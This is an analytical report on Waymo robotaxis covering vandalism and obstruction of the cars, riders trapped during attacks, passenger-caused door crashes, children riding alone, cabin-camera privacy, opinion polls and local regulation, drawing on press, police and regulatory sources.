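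The group tried to leave passengers alone and to avoid bus stops and the middle of intersections. But on July 8 its members tried to stop a Waymo with a woman inside. They hadn't seen her through the dark windows until she swore at them. The city's transit agency was also worried about stalled driverless cars delaying buses and emergency crews, and it said it did not endorse anything that would disable more of them.

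The protest drew publicity, with one of the group's posts getting about 4.6 million views within days, but it did not stop the expansion. The vote was delayed until August, when the commission approved round-the-clock service 3–1. The organizers spoke to NPR, whose story KQED republished, only on condition of anonymity because it was unclear whether their protest was legal.

### Fires in San Francisco and Los Angeles

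On the evening of February 10, 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo. According to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*, about a dozen people smashed its windows and spray-painted it while others cheered, and then someone threw a firework inside. The fire destroyed the car but injured nobody. San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024) identifies the suspect as a 14-year-old boy, and prosecutors charged him.

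The motive is unclear. Mollman (2024), in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*, could not tell whether the celebrations had got out of hand or people wanted to attack a robotaxi. According to Autobody News' *Waymo Driverless Robotaxi Attacked, Set on Fire in San Francisco*, a software engineer who was nearby said the Waymo was involved in a small traffic holdup before the first person jumped on its hood. If he is right, the attack began partly out of impatience with a stopped car.

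The Los Angeles fires had less to do with how the cars drive. On June 8, 2025, people burned five Waymos downtown during protests against federal immigration raids. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) describes aerial footage of the remains. Time (2025), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that protesters smashed the windows of a row of parked Waymos, slashed their tires and painted slogans against the immigration agency on them before setting them on fire.

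Waymo said that at least six of its cars were damaged during anti-ICE protests and that no riders or employees were hurt. Mathews (2025) notes in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* that people also damaged rental scooters, and that it was unclear whether anyone had singled out the robotaxis. Analysts valued each car at $150,000 to $200,000, so the five burned cars may have been worth as much as $1 million. Waymo stopped serving downtown the next day.

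### The Denver eggings

The man who has been egging Waymos in Denver since September 2026 has caused far less damage, which is the main reason he has not been charged. Waymo counted 30 or more incidents, and a company investigator reported seven of them to the police, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). None of the accounts mentions a rider in the cars.

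The motive of the man who trapped Waymos with traffic cones is unknown. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, suggests that he may resent the competition, but this is a guess based on a registration record showing that his Toyota belongs to a fleet that Lyft drivers can lease.

The district attorney's office treated the case as a civil matter. By Tangermann's account, Waymo's cleaning costs came to roughly $2,000, or less than $70 an incident. A spokesman said the office was still collecting evidence of potential damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. The office's public explanation concerned only damage to the cars, although the man had also trapped them with his Toyota and traffic cones. A human taxi driver could have complained about being trapped.

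### Riders inside the car

Obstruction is more serious when someone is in the car. In 2024 Amina Green, a technologist and writer in San Francisco, filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and harassed her while it waited for them to move. According to Hoodline (2026), they wanted her phone number. In another video from that year, three women scream as vandals spray-paint their robotaxi. These cases and the next one appear in a New York Times article that The Star republished as *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*.

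In January 2026 Doug Fulop was riding home in San Francisco with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of their Waymo, turned back and began screaming at them. The man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers, who could not take over the driving, called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing near it, and that they would be fine with the doors locked.

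The attack lasted about six minutes. Bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away. A police report supported Fulop's account. A Waymo spokesperson called the incident very unfortunate but "a rare occurrence", and said that support staff had stayed on the phone throughout.

Locked doors gave Sherman Watson less protection when two men attacked the Waymo he was riding in at a San Francisco intersection late at night on May 9, 2026. According to AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Remained Immobilized While Vandals Smashed Vehicle with Passenger Inside* (2026), the car did not move after one man grabbed its bumper, and remote staff declined Watson's request to drive it away. The men smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson, who was in the front passenger seat, reported a possible cut from the glass and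 later sought therapy.

Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, adds that the attack lasted about 10 minutes and that Watson had no way to honk the horn. Waymo refused to give Watson its video of the attack, saying he had no proper legal justification. Police recorded the case as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo pressed charges. Both accounts rely on the same San Francisco Chronicle interview with Watson, so they don't confirm each other.

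Some trapped riders still preferred having no driver. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author whose account also appears in The Star, said five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They left after about five minutes. He felt safe because the car's cameras were recording, and he thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Green also concluded that a Waymo was safer than a ride-hailing car, because some drivers had made her uncomfortable. Fulop, however, stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. Attackers never got through the glass in the cases where riders felt safe, but they did in Watson's.

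### Why anyone can stop the car

A robotaxi stops for people nearby to avoid hitting them, whatever those people intend. In a harmless example, a Waymo carrying an Axios reporter in Denver stopped for a woman who seemed ready to cross away from a crosswalk (Axios, 2026). She waved it on twice, but it didn't move, so she threw up her hands and crossed. The same caution kept Fulop's car in place, although the man outside had told the passengers he wanted to kill them.

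A pedestrian who exploits this caution to cross delays the car by a few seconds, but an attacker can keep it stopped for as long as he likes. A human taxi driver could drive away, and an attacker standing in front of the taxi has to consider that the driver might panic and accelerate. Camara and Fox argue that a small risk of this kind keeps pedestrians from taking advantage of human drivers. Such a risk might have shortened the attack on Fulop, but the attacker could also have been killed.

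In its reassurance about the locked doors, Waymo assumes that riders are better protected than the person outside. This is usually true, since a moving car can kill someone on foot and most people can't quickly break into a locked one. But the risk to riders grows as an attack goes on, and a rule based only on whether someone is standing near the car doesn't account for this.

An exception for attacks would be hard to apply, because people often stand close to robotaxis for harmless reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 people who linger in front of a stopped robotaxi is an attacker, and that Waymo's remote staff recognize 95% of attackers and mistake 1% of other people for attackers. Of 100,000 people, they would correctly identify 95 attackers and wrongly identify 999 others, so more than nine in ten of the cars they told to leave would have a harmless person close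 by. Most of those people would get out of the way, but a company that wants to avoid ever hitting a pedestrian has good reason not to make the exception. Staff would be right more often if they acted only after a rider called for help, as Fulop and Watson both did, because few riders would call about a harmless person.

The rule explains less about the Los Angeles fires, because if the cars were already parked when protesters reached them, nobody needed to make them stop.

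### Protest, pranks, rivalry, crime and unrest

Some incidents had little to do with the vehicle being a robotaxi. San Francisco prosecutors charged one person over 17 Waymo tire slashings in 2024, and KQED reports that police also accused the suspect of slashing the tires of a rental car, a tow truck and five occupied vehicles. The suspect pleaded not guilty. In January 2025, Los Angeles police arrested a man who had got into a Waymo and refused to leave, which The Washington Times (2025) describes as an attempt to commandeer it. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that police arrested another man in July 2026 over a daytime attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood.

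Other people seem to have interfered with robotaxis for fun. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a late-night crowd in San Francisco's Marina District that cheered as a man jumped off the top of a Waymo. At one point three of the cars had stalled, and police had to clear the crowd.

The distinction matters because a measure that deters one kind of obstruction may do nothing about another.

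| Kind | Clearest case | What would probably reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Week of Cone, 2023 | Giving residents more say over where the cars operate |
| Prank | Marina crowd, 2025 | Keeping cars away from late-night crowds |
| Rivalry over jobs | None confirmed; possibly Denver, 2026 | Help for drivers who lose income |
| Crime | Tire slashings, 2024 | Video evidence and prosecution |
| Unrest | Los Angeles, 2025 | Withdrawing cars before crowds reach them |

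Many cases fit more than one row. The Chinatown fire involved a celebrating crowd, possibly a traffic holdup, and a juvenile suspect. The man in the Jeep in Chandler had a grievance about his son and also enjoyed himself. The men who harassed Green seem to have been interested in her, not the car, so winning over people who dislike robotaxis would not have helped her.

Penalties could also backfire with protesters such as Safe Street Rebel, which wanted attention and would have gotten more of it from a trial. But a person who slashes tires at random probably doesn't want a trial, and Waymo's cameras make one more likely.

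Onlookers cheered in Chinatown, in the Marina, during the attack on Fulop and when Safe Street Rebel stopped cars. Changing Lanes expresses hope that good manners will restrain people who take advantage of robotaxis, but in these cases some of the public sided with the people interfering with the cars. Cases with cheering crowds are more likely to reach the news because they make better videos.

### How often it happens

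Waymo called the Arizona attacks "extremely rare" in 2019 and used similar words after the attack on Fulop. Neither those statements nor the police and press accounts of these cases give a rate of attacks per mile or per trip.

Waymo's vans in Chandler had roughly one known attack every 870,000 miles. This estimate assumes 21 attacks over two years and the 2018 pace Waymo reported for Arizona, more than 25,000 miles a day. The real rate was probably higher, because the vans presumably drove less at first. Police also may not have heard about every attack, since CarAdvice's *Arizonans attack self-driving Waymo vans at least 21 times* notes that backup drivers usually called a company dispatcher first. At the Chandler rate, today's fleet, which drives about 4 million miles a week, would have about 240 attacks a year. This figure only gives a sense of scale, because the Chandler vans were test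 vehicles with an employee on board, driving in a suburb.

Riders' risk is most naturally measured per trip. Waymo provided about 15 million trips in 2025. If attackers had trapped riders 100 times that year, a number chosen only for illustration, the rate would have been one in 150,000 trips. Someone who rode twice a week for 10 years would then have about a 0.7% chance of being trapped. Waymo could call that rare, but a rider like Fulop could still reasonably decide not to take a robotaxi at night.

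Police records are incomplete. In Denver they cover seven of at least 30 incidents, and a label like "malicious mischief" doesn't show whether a passenger was inside. Editors may treat the first burning robotaxi as a national story and ignore the tenth, so news coverage could fall even as attacks become more common.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because a few people can cause most of the incidents. Waymo, police and prosecutors attribute 51 of the incidents described here to three people: 30 in Denver, 17 tire slashings, and four acts of vandalism in San Francisco. San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced charges for those four. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Waymo started in Denver with only "dozens" of cars. If there were 60, the incidents attributed to one man there amount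 to one for every two cars in under three months.

Repeat offenders also make trends harder to detect. If 30 people each attack one car in a year, chance alone would typically change the next year's total by five or six, about the square root of 30. If three people each attack 10 cars, the typical variation is about 17, because each person who starts or stops changes the total by 10. One arrest or one new offender could then be mistaken for a citywide change in attitudes. To tell the difference, Waymo would have to publish the number of separate offenders, which it could estimate from its cars' video, as well as the number of attacks.

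## Case reports of passenger behavior

Besides driving, taxi drivers check that the doors are shut and that people have buckled up, look in the mirror for cyclists before anyone gets out, and help with bags. They can refuse to carry a child who is alone or someone who is too drunk to ride, and they can end a trip if something goes wrong. In a robotaxi, passengers have to do some of this themselves, and the operator has to handle the rest with software, cameras and remote staff.

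Before a company can charge for driverless rides in California, the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires a passenger safety plan. The plan must explain how riders will get in and out safely, how they can reach the company, and how the company will respond to hostile people inside or outside the car. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Waymo's latest plan includes an on-screen way to ask for urgent help and a tool that lets staff send a replacement car when a trip is interrupted. Commission staff approved the plan in August 2026. They checked whether it met the requirements, so their approval is not evidence that the measures work.

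### Doors opened into cyclists

Around noon on February 16, 2025, Jenifer Hanki was cycling in a marked bike lane in San Francisco when a passenger in a stopped Waymo opened a rear door in front of her. She hit the door, fell against a second Waymo on the other side of the lane, and left in an ambulance. In *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (Hanki, 2025), she alleges that the first car had stopped at a curb reserved for large commercial vehicles and that the second was pulling across the bike lane to drop off its own passengers. Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025) on what appears to be the same crash describes the second car as already parked, but in both accounts the two robotaxis were using opposite sides of the bike lane for drop-offs at the same time.

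Waymo designed a feature called Safe Exit to prevent such crashes. It uses the car's driving sensors to warn riders about other road users nearby, according to Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023). Hanki alleges, citing the passengers, that the car gave no alert, which Waymo denies. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, suggests that even when the chime works, it may not always be loud enough, and cites a Reddit commenter who said it sounds like the car's routine notifications.

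Hanki also alleges that the passengers left without helping her and that Waymo chose not to identify them. In an ordinary taxi, the driver would have been a witness. Her case was still active in June 2026, according to Hoodline.

Other crashes depended on where the car was when the rider got out:

- In September 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped for a drop-off with a bike lane on its right. A rider opened the rear door into a cyclist, who later went to urgent care, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA.
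- In another case that Waymo reported to NHTSA, the car was not dropping anyone off. It was in a queue at a red light when a rider opened the door into a cyclist.
- In January 2026, a Waymo stopped in its traffic lane with its hazard lights on. A rider opened the left door into an SUV that was going around the car, as Waymo told NHTSA.

Understanding AI does not count door crashes as failures of the driving software. That is fair for the crash at the red light, where the car had to stop and the rider chose to get out, but less convincing when the software chooses to let people out in a traffic lane or beside a bike lane. In Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests asking of such stops, "would a taxi stop here?" Often it would, and human drivers don't reliably prevent these crashes either. Uber, for example, settled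 a similar lawsuit in 2023. Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that choosing where to stop is a complex challenge and that it supports more passenger loading zones.

### How often doors cause injuries

Understanding AI reviewed the 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Only three were door crashes, but two of those were among the seven crashes that caused significant injuries, meaning moderate or serious injuries or a hospital stay. In all three, the door hit someone on a bicycle or scooter.

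Waymo was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week that spring, or some 6.5 million over six months, so the three door injuries amount to roughly one per 2 million rides. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 700,000 to one in 10 million. At today's pace of more than half a million rides a week, the central estimate would mean about 12 injuries a year. The newsletter's review of the next seven months doesn't list door crashes separately, but it mentions only two crashes, out of 78, in which another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a direction other than behind during a pickup or drop-off, so door injuries do not seem to have become much more common.

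Door crashes involving human-driven cars in San Francisco injured an average of 55 people a year from 2014 to 2019, according to Hoodline. That figure covers every car in the city, most of which were not dropping off passengers in traffic. A fair comparison with robotaxis would require door injuries per drop-off for human-driven taxis and ride-hailing cars.

Waymo estimated that through June 2025 its cars had 78% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had. The cyclist estimate by Teoh and colleagues rests on only three crashes. Neither figure separates door crashes from the rest, so Waymo's software could be much better than people at not driving into cyclists while its passengers open doors as carelessly as passengers in other cars.

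Teoh and colleagues also found at least one unbelted person in five of the 33 occupied Waymos in their sample of more serious crashes. Waymo points out in its reports that riders in door crashes have often just unbuckled to get out, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that riders ignore their belts without a driver to remind them.

### Riders who leave too soon, or don't leave

In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a Waymo that was traveling at 35 mph and got out before it had stopped. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted the car. His foot was not broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman while pulling over in 2023. Staying still is usually right, but a taxi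 driver would have got out, looked under the car and moved it.

When a passenger leaves a door open, a robotaxi can't drive away until someone shuts it. A taxi driver could do this in a few seconds, but Waymo has paid gig workers to go and close doors while the cars wait, sometimes in traffic.

Remote staff can speak to a sleeping rider through the car, but they can't shake the rider awake, and on camera a heavy sleeper may look much like someone who has overdosed. Calling an ambulance in both cases is the cautious choice, though it will sometimes send a crew to someone who only needed to be woken.

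Robotaxis also have no driver to keep passengers away from the controls. Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel and pedals, so a rider can climb into the driver's seat, while Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel. Neither design stops a person from refusing to get out, like the man whom Los Angeles police arrested in a Waymo in January 2025.

The tennis instructor Daniel Linley alleges that a Waymo's trunk would not open at the end of his ride, even after he pressed the button in the app. According to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo drove off with SF tennis instructor's equipment in trunk, suit alleges*, he was on the phone with Waymo about the trunk when the car drove off with $1,000 worth of his equipment.

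### Children riding alone

In California, a Waymo account holder must be at least 18. An age check at sign-up covers only the account holder, who may be a parent at home, and the car has no driver to see who gets in. When commission staff asked in May 2026 how Waymo keeps children from riding alone, the company said it also detects minors inside the car and intervenes, and may act against the account.

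These measures have not kept all children out. CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) records that Waymo admitted people have used its service to transport unaccompanied minors. The Service Employees International Union, whose members include ride-hailing drivers, filed a complaint about this in March 2026 and wants the commission to fine Waymo and suspend its permit.

The dispute is over the wording of a 2020 order, which requires operators to ensure that only adults can charter their cars. Waymo argues that the order bars a 15-year-old from booking a ride but not from taking one that an adult has booked. Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026) quotes the rule more broadly, as a ban on anyone under 18 traveling unaccompanied, which would make Waymo's reading hard to support. Waymo also says the union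 should not be able to bring the case for its drivers, because ride-hailing drivers have carried unaccompanied minors too. If they have, a human driver does not guarantee that an age rule will be enforced.

Opening briefs are due on December 7, 2026, and replies on December 23. In a separate proceeding, the commission is considering what extra safeguards a driverless car would need to carry a minor alone. Waymo's reading of the order would be bad for safety if it led the company to stop checking, but a strict ban also has a drawback, because some of these teenagers would ride with a stranger or drive themselves instead.

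### Gel pellets in San Mateo

On July 6, 2026, two 15-year-old boys rode around San Mateo, south of San Francisco, in a Waymo, drinking and shooting Orbeez, soft water-filled beads, into the street. Ding (2026) reports in *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* that a Waymo representative called the police and the company directed the car into a parking lot. The boys stayed inside although the doors were unlocked.

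A police spokesperson told KTVU that Waymo's representative had described the passengers passing a black firearm back and forth and hiding it from people outside, and had said that it recoiled (*Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns*). About half a dozen officers ordered the boys out, found a toy gun and an open container of alcohol, and handed the boys over to their parents.

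Waymo's response stopped two boys from shooting beads from the car, which could have hurt someone. Police warned that the beads are dangerous when fired from a moving vehicle or when dried and hardened. But the person on the phone mistook the toy for a gun, so officers treated the boys as possible gunmen. A driver in the front seat would probably have recognized the toy or told them to stop. Waymo did not answer the Associated Press's questions about whether it had told the boys the car was pulling over or how it had learned what they were doing, so outsiders can't tell whether software, remote staff or a passer-by noticed first.

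Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) mentions an earlier case in which Waymo reported two men in Los Angeles for drinking in the car, but the only source for that case is Reddit. Cabin cameras don't reveal all misuse. In June 2026, a burglar stole activewear from a San Francisco yoga studio and left in a Waymo, where he could have looked like a customer with his shopping.

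### What cabin cameras cost riders

Waymo says on its support page that it uses cabin cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost items and help in emergencies. It says it does not use facial recognition. Staff may review video after someone reports a problem and occasionally watch live in urgent cases. In NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier compares this to a taxi driver watching passengers in the rear-view mirror. He adds that many Uber cars already have a camera facing the back seat.

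Unlike a driver's mirror, a robotaxi's cameras record passengers. In San Mateo, possible charges against the boys depended on what the video from inside the car showed. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, told NPR that laws may require a carrier to report some dangers, but he worries that companies could use such duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately. He also doubts that riders know how companies will use the recordings. Google, Waymo's sister company, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in more than 80% of cases. Those figures cover all of Google's services worldwide, so they don't show how often police get video from robotaxis.

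Robotaxi passengers may not much mind being monitored. Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in China for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*. The passengers generally knew that the car was monitoring them, adjusted their behavior accordingly, and were more indifferent than opposed to data collection. But all 18 were under 30 and had chosen to ride, so the sample excluded people who avoid robotaxis because of the cameras.

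Much of a taxi driver's work can be done without video of the passengers. Safe Exit monitors the street, and simple sensors can detect an open door or an unfastened belt. Staff need to see the cabin to judge whether someone is unconscious, armed or underage, but a brief live view would usually be enough. Stored video is most useful for establishing later what happened, such as whether an alert sounded before a door opened. The company decides who sees stored video, and it refused Sherman Watson's request after the attack on his car.

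### Why tests before launch miss this

Many early road tests had an employee at the wheel, whose presence discourages passengers from misbehaving. Few teenagers would shoot toy guns from the back seat with an adult in front, so these tests can't show how many would do it otherwise. Deng and He's interviewees saw a car without a driver as a semi-private space and felt freer to do personal things in it. This behavioral adaptation by passengers begins only once the car has no driver.

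Even without an employee in the car, tests don't fully show how paying riders will behave if the passengers are themselves employees or selected volunteers. Employees know the rules and could lose their jobs for breaking them, and volunteers tend to be interested in the technology. Neither group includes many burglars or 15-year-olds using a parent's account. Paying riders are also less experienced. NPR cites a Pew survey in which only 5% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car, so most passengers in a new city will be learning what the chimes mean on their first trip.

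California also lets companies run driverless pilots in which passengers ride free. These pilots can include a wider public before a company starts charging, but they would need to be very large to reveal rare problems. At one door injury per 2 million rides, the chance of at least one injury in a pilot of 100,000 rides is about 5%, and it would take about 6 million rides to raise that chance to 95%. Testing can reveal common mistakes, such as leaving doors open, much sooner, provided that test riders make them as often as the public does.

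## Surveys, complaints and local politics

Far more people walk, drive or sleep near robotaxis than ride in them, and unlike passengers, they usually had no say in it. Interviews and polls record what these people think of the cars. Some also complain to the city, and a few of those complaints lead to changes in the rules.

### Living and riding with the cars

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities with robotaxis and counted how many raised each subject. Twenty-seven described a driverless car that had got stuck or blocked traffic, sometimes in front of emergency crews. Nineteen said people were more cautious around the cars, 17 mentioned letting them pass first, and 10 described taking advantage of them. The interviewers didn't ask directly about taking advantage, so some of the other 42 may have done it without mentioning it.

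One interviewee said that a driver who needs to merge can "definitely merge in front of that robot car". Two others described playing with the cars. One enjoyed stepping off the curb at the last second to make them stop. The other had ridden a bicycle very slowly in front of a Cruise car to see what would happen, and the car slowed to a stop.

Interviewees who trusted the cars, or found them reliable, were more likely to mention taking advantage of them. This fits the Dutch road test in which drivers with more trust signaled shorter gaps. The interview finding is still weak evidence, because Nordhoff and colleagues sorted the interviews into about 80 themes, which makes more than 3,000 possible pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about 150 of those pairs could look related by chance.

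Seventeen interviewees described more frustration around robotaxis, for example when one hesitated at an intersection, and 10 described less. One interviewee, who had given human drivers the finger, no longer felt any road rage because a robotaxi has nobody in it to be angry at.

Passengers are affected when other drivers take advantage of a robotaxi. In Deng and He's interviews from late 2025, a 28-year-old man in Guangzhou complained that "other cars dare to cut in front of it" and that the robotaxi then drives very slowly. He wouldn't take one when in a hurry. He also praised robotaxis for staying calm when someone cuts in, whereas some human drivers start an argument. A woman in Wuhan said her robotaxi kept braking hard when other cars overtook it or changed lanes. The man had taken two or three rides and the woman had taken one, so we can't tell from their accounts how often this happens.

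### Opinion in places with and without robotaxis

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all comfortable" (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among people who had ridden in one, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of people who hadn't.

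Riding in a robotaxi may make people more comfortable with robotaxis, but the survey can't show that it does. About 2% of adults are comfortable and have taken a ride, and nearly 5% are comfortable but never have. So about three in ten comfortable people have taken a ride, compared with one in 30 of everyone else. The figures would be the same if riding changed nobody's mind and comfortable people were nine times as likely to try it.

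According to InsideEVs, a survey of more than 3,000 American consumers found that 52% of those living in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34% elsewhere. Evan Roth Smith, a pollster for the group behind the survey, told City & State (2026) that exposure seems to make people more comfortable with the cars. But Waymo started in places like Phoenix and San Francisco, where people may already have been keener on the technology.

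Recent local polls asked different questions, so the answers can't be ranked. The San Francisco figures below come from a Chronicle poll that Mass Transit republished, and the Denver figures from Axios' *Poll* (2026). The Texas figures come from FOX 4's *Poll*, and the Toronto result from Wilson's *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (2026).

| Place and date | Waymo service at the time | Result |
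|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2026 | Established | 42% call self-driving cars a good thing, 18% react negatively, 39% have mixed feelings |
| Austin, June 2026 | Open since 2025 | 36% consider the cars safe |
| Dallas and Houston, June 2026 | Open since early 2026 | 25% and 22% consider them safe |
| Denver, August 2026 | About to open | Of those who had never ridden, 58% are unlikely to and 32% are likely to |
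| Toronto, November 2026 | None | Residents accept testing only with a human at the wheel |

The Texas poll is the only one of these that used the same question in cities with different amounts of robotaxi experience. A group campaigning for stricter safety rules commissioned it, though that shouldn't affect the ranking of the cities. Austin is also a technology hub, which could explain the gap even if exposure had no effect.

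Repeating a question in one city avoids some of these problems. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) found that support for driverless passenger service in San Francisco rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. GrowSF is a local political group, but it used the same wording both times, and a change this large is probably real. Familiarity may not explain all of it, because Cruise, whose cars caused much of the trouble in 2023, had left by the second poll. The Chronicle's 42% in 2026 isn't directly comparable with GrowSF's 67%, because the Chronicle offered a "mixed" option and GrowSF didn't.

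National opinion has moved less. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), based on 2,898 vehicle owners, found that awareness of self-driving cars was growing faster than confidence in them. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it. Both can happen at once because someone can find a taxi convenient and still dislike how the company's cars affect their street.

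People also rate safety from accidents and safety from crime differently. In LABarometer, a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026, only 9% rated driverless cars safe from accidents. This was the lowest figure for any kind of transport, though the gap with Uber and Lyft (12%) could be due to chance. For safety from harassment and crime, the figures were 23% for driverless cars and 17% for Uber and Lyft, and nearly all of that difference came from women. The researchers couldn't tell whether people who worried about accidents distrusted Waymo's technology or the way other drivers would react to it.

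### Costs to the neighbors

San Francisco's disputes in 2023 were mostly about blocked streets. Transit agency logs that Wired obtained list 12 incidents between September 2022 and early March 2023 in which driverless cars delayed buses or trains, by at least 83 minutes in total. By August 2023, the fire department had counted 55 cases that year in which driverless cars got in its crews' way.

If 30 people were on board each time, passengers lost about 40 hours in total to the transit delays over half a year, which is tiny for a big city's transit system. Averages are much less reassuring for fire engines, because one delay of a few minutes could be fatal. The fire department's count of 55 doesn't include how long its crews waited.

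Noise affects fewer people, but it does so every night. In August 2024, residents near a San Francisco parking lot complained that the Waymo cars there were honking at each other at around 4 a.m. Waymo had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed toward them. This helped prevent minor collisions on the street, but in a lot full of Waymos the cars kept triggering each other's horns. The company changed the software.

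In Santa Monica, neighbors of two Waymo charging lots complained about beeping, lights and activity through the night, and some blocked cars from entering. The city ordered the lots to stop operating between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. In December 2025 Waymo sued the city over the order, and the city sued back, calling the lots a public nuisance. Waymo has a reason to keep chargers near its riders, because its cars would drive more empty miles to a distant depot. Moving the lots to an industrial area would spare these neighbors the disturbance but add some traffic to other streets.

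The most disruptive case of 2026 came on July 4, as crowds left San Francisco's fireworks show. Barmann describes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie told the state's transportation secretary that Waymos "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. Two days before Lurie's letter, Uber, which competes with Waymo in the city, had sent its own letter blaming Waymo. Waymo responded that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl.

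It's hard to say how much of the jam Waymo caused. The streets were already congested, and the city's transit agency apologized for the evening too. Barmann doesn't say how many cars stalled, but even a small number might have mattered a lot, because a few cars stopped on a connecting road can hold up thousands of people. During the December 2025 power outage, hundreds of Waymos stalled, according to Mass Transit.

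### Crashes avoided and time gained

Robotaxis have these drawbacks, but they crash less than human drivers. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo had 139 fewer police-reportable crashes over 50 million miles than human drivers would have had. If that rate still holds at 4 million miles a week, the fleet avoids about 11 such crashes a week. Some of the people who benefit are pedestrians and drivers who will never ride in a robotaxi.

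Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transportation chief, told the Chronicle that this comparison leaves out added traffic. He argues that robotaxis create conditions for more crashes by putting more cars on the road, even if they don't cause the crashes themselves. County studies found that Uber and Lyft accounted for two-thirds of the growth in San Francisco's traffic between 2010 and 2016.

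How much this weakens the safety case depends on what the ride replaces. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a rider, so its cars drive about 1.9 miles for every mile with one. At the insurance institute's crash rates, that works out to about 2.5 police-reportable crashes per million miles with a rider, compared with 4.1 for people driving themselves. Replacing private car trips with robotaxi trips therefore still reduces crashes by about 40%. Replacing walks or bus rides puts more cars on the street and probably adds some risk.

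Time savings are harder to document. The riders Deng and He studied more often described losing time than saving it, for example by walking 10 or 20 minutes to a fixed pickup point. Riders do gain the use of their time in the car. One woman Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed warmed up her voice on the way to an audition, which she would have been embarrassed to do in front of an Uber driver.

People who would otherwise have driven gain the most. If a quarter of Waymo's half a million weekly rides replace a 15-minute drive, riders get back about 31,000 hours a week, probably far more than everyone else loses because of the cars in an ordinary week. The share and the trip length are guesses. Even if they are right, someone kept awake by the cars in Santa Monica gets none of those hours, so a large net benefit doesn't resolve the neighbors' complaints.

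### How a complaint becomes a rule

California cities can't refuse robotaxis a license. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides where cars may drive without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers, so Lurie wrote to a state official about traffic in his own city. He asked for more openness with local agencies and for Waymo to show that it can handle major events before it operates in them, but he doesn't seem to have asked for a ban at such events.

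Cities have more power over land than over robotaxis on the road. Santa Monica could act directly because its dispute was about parking lots. San Francisco's complaints in 2023 were about moving cars, so its transport and fire officials had to take them to the commission, which approved the expansion anyway. The city then challenged the decision in court, and the service kept growing.

State regulators have acted faster after serious incidents than after complaints. A week after the commission's vote in August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet. The department suspended Cruise's permits that October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered a construction closure, Fortune reported. Complaints may still matter because they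 give regulators a record to consult after a serious incident.

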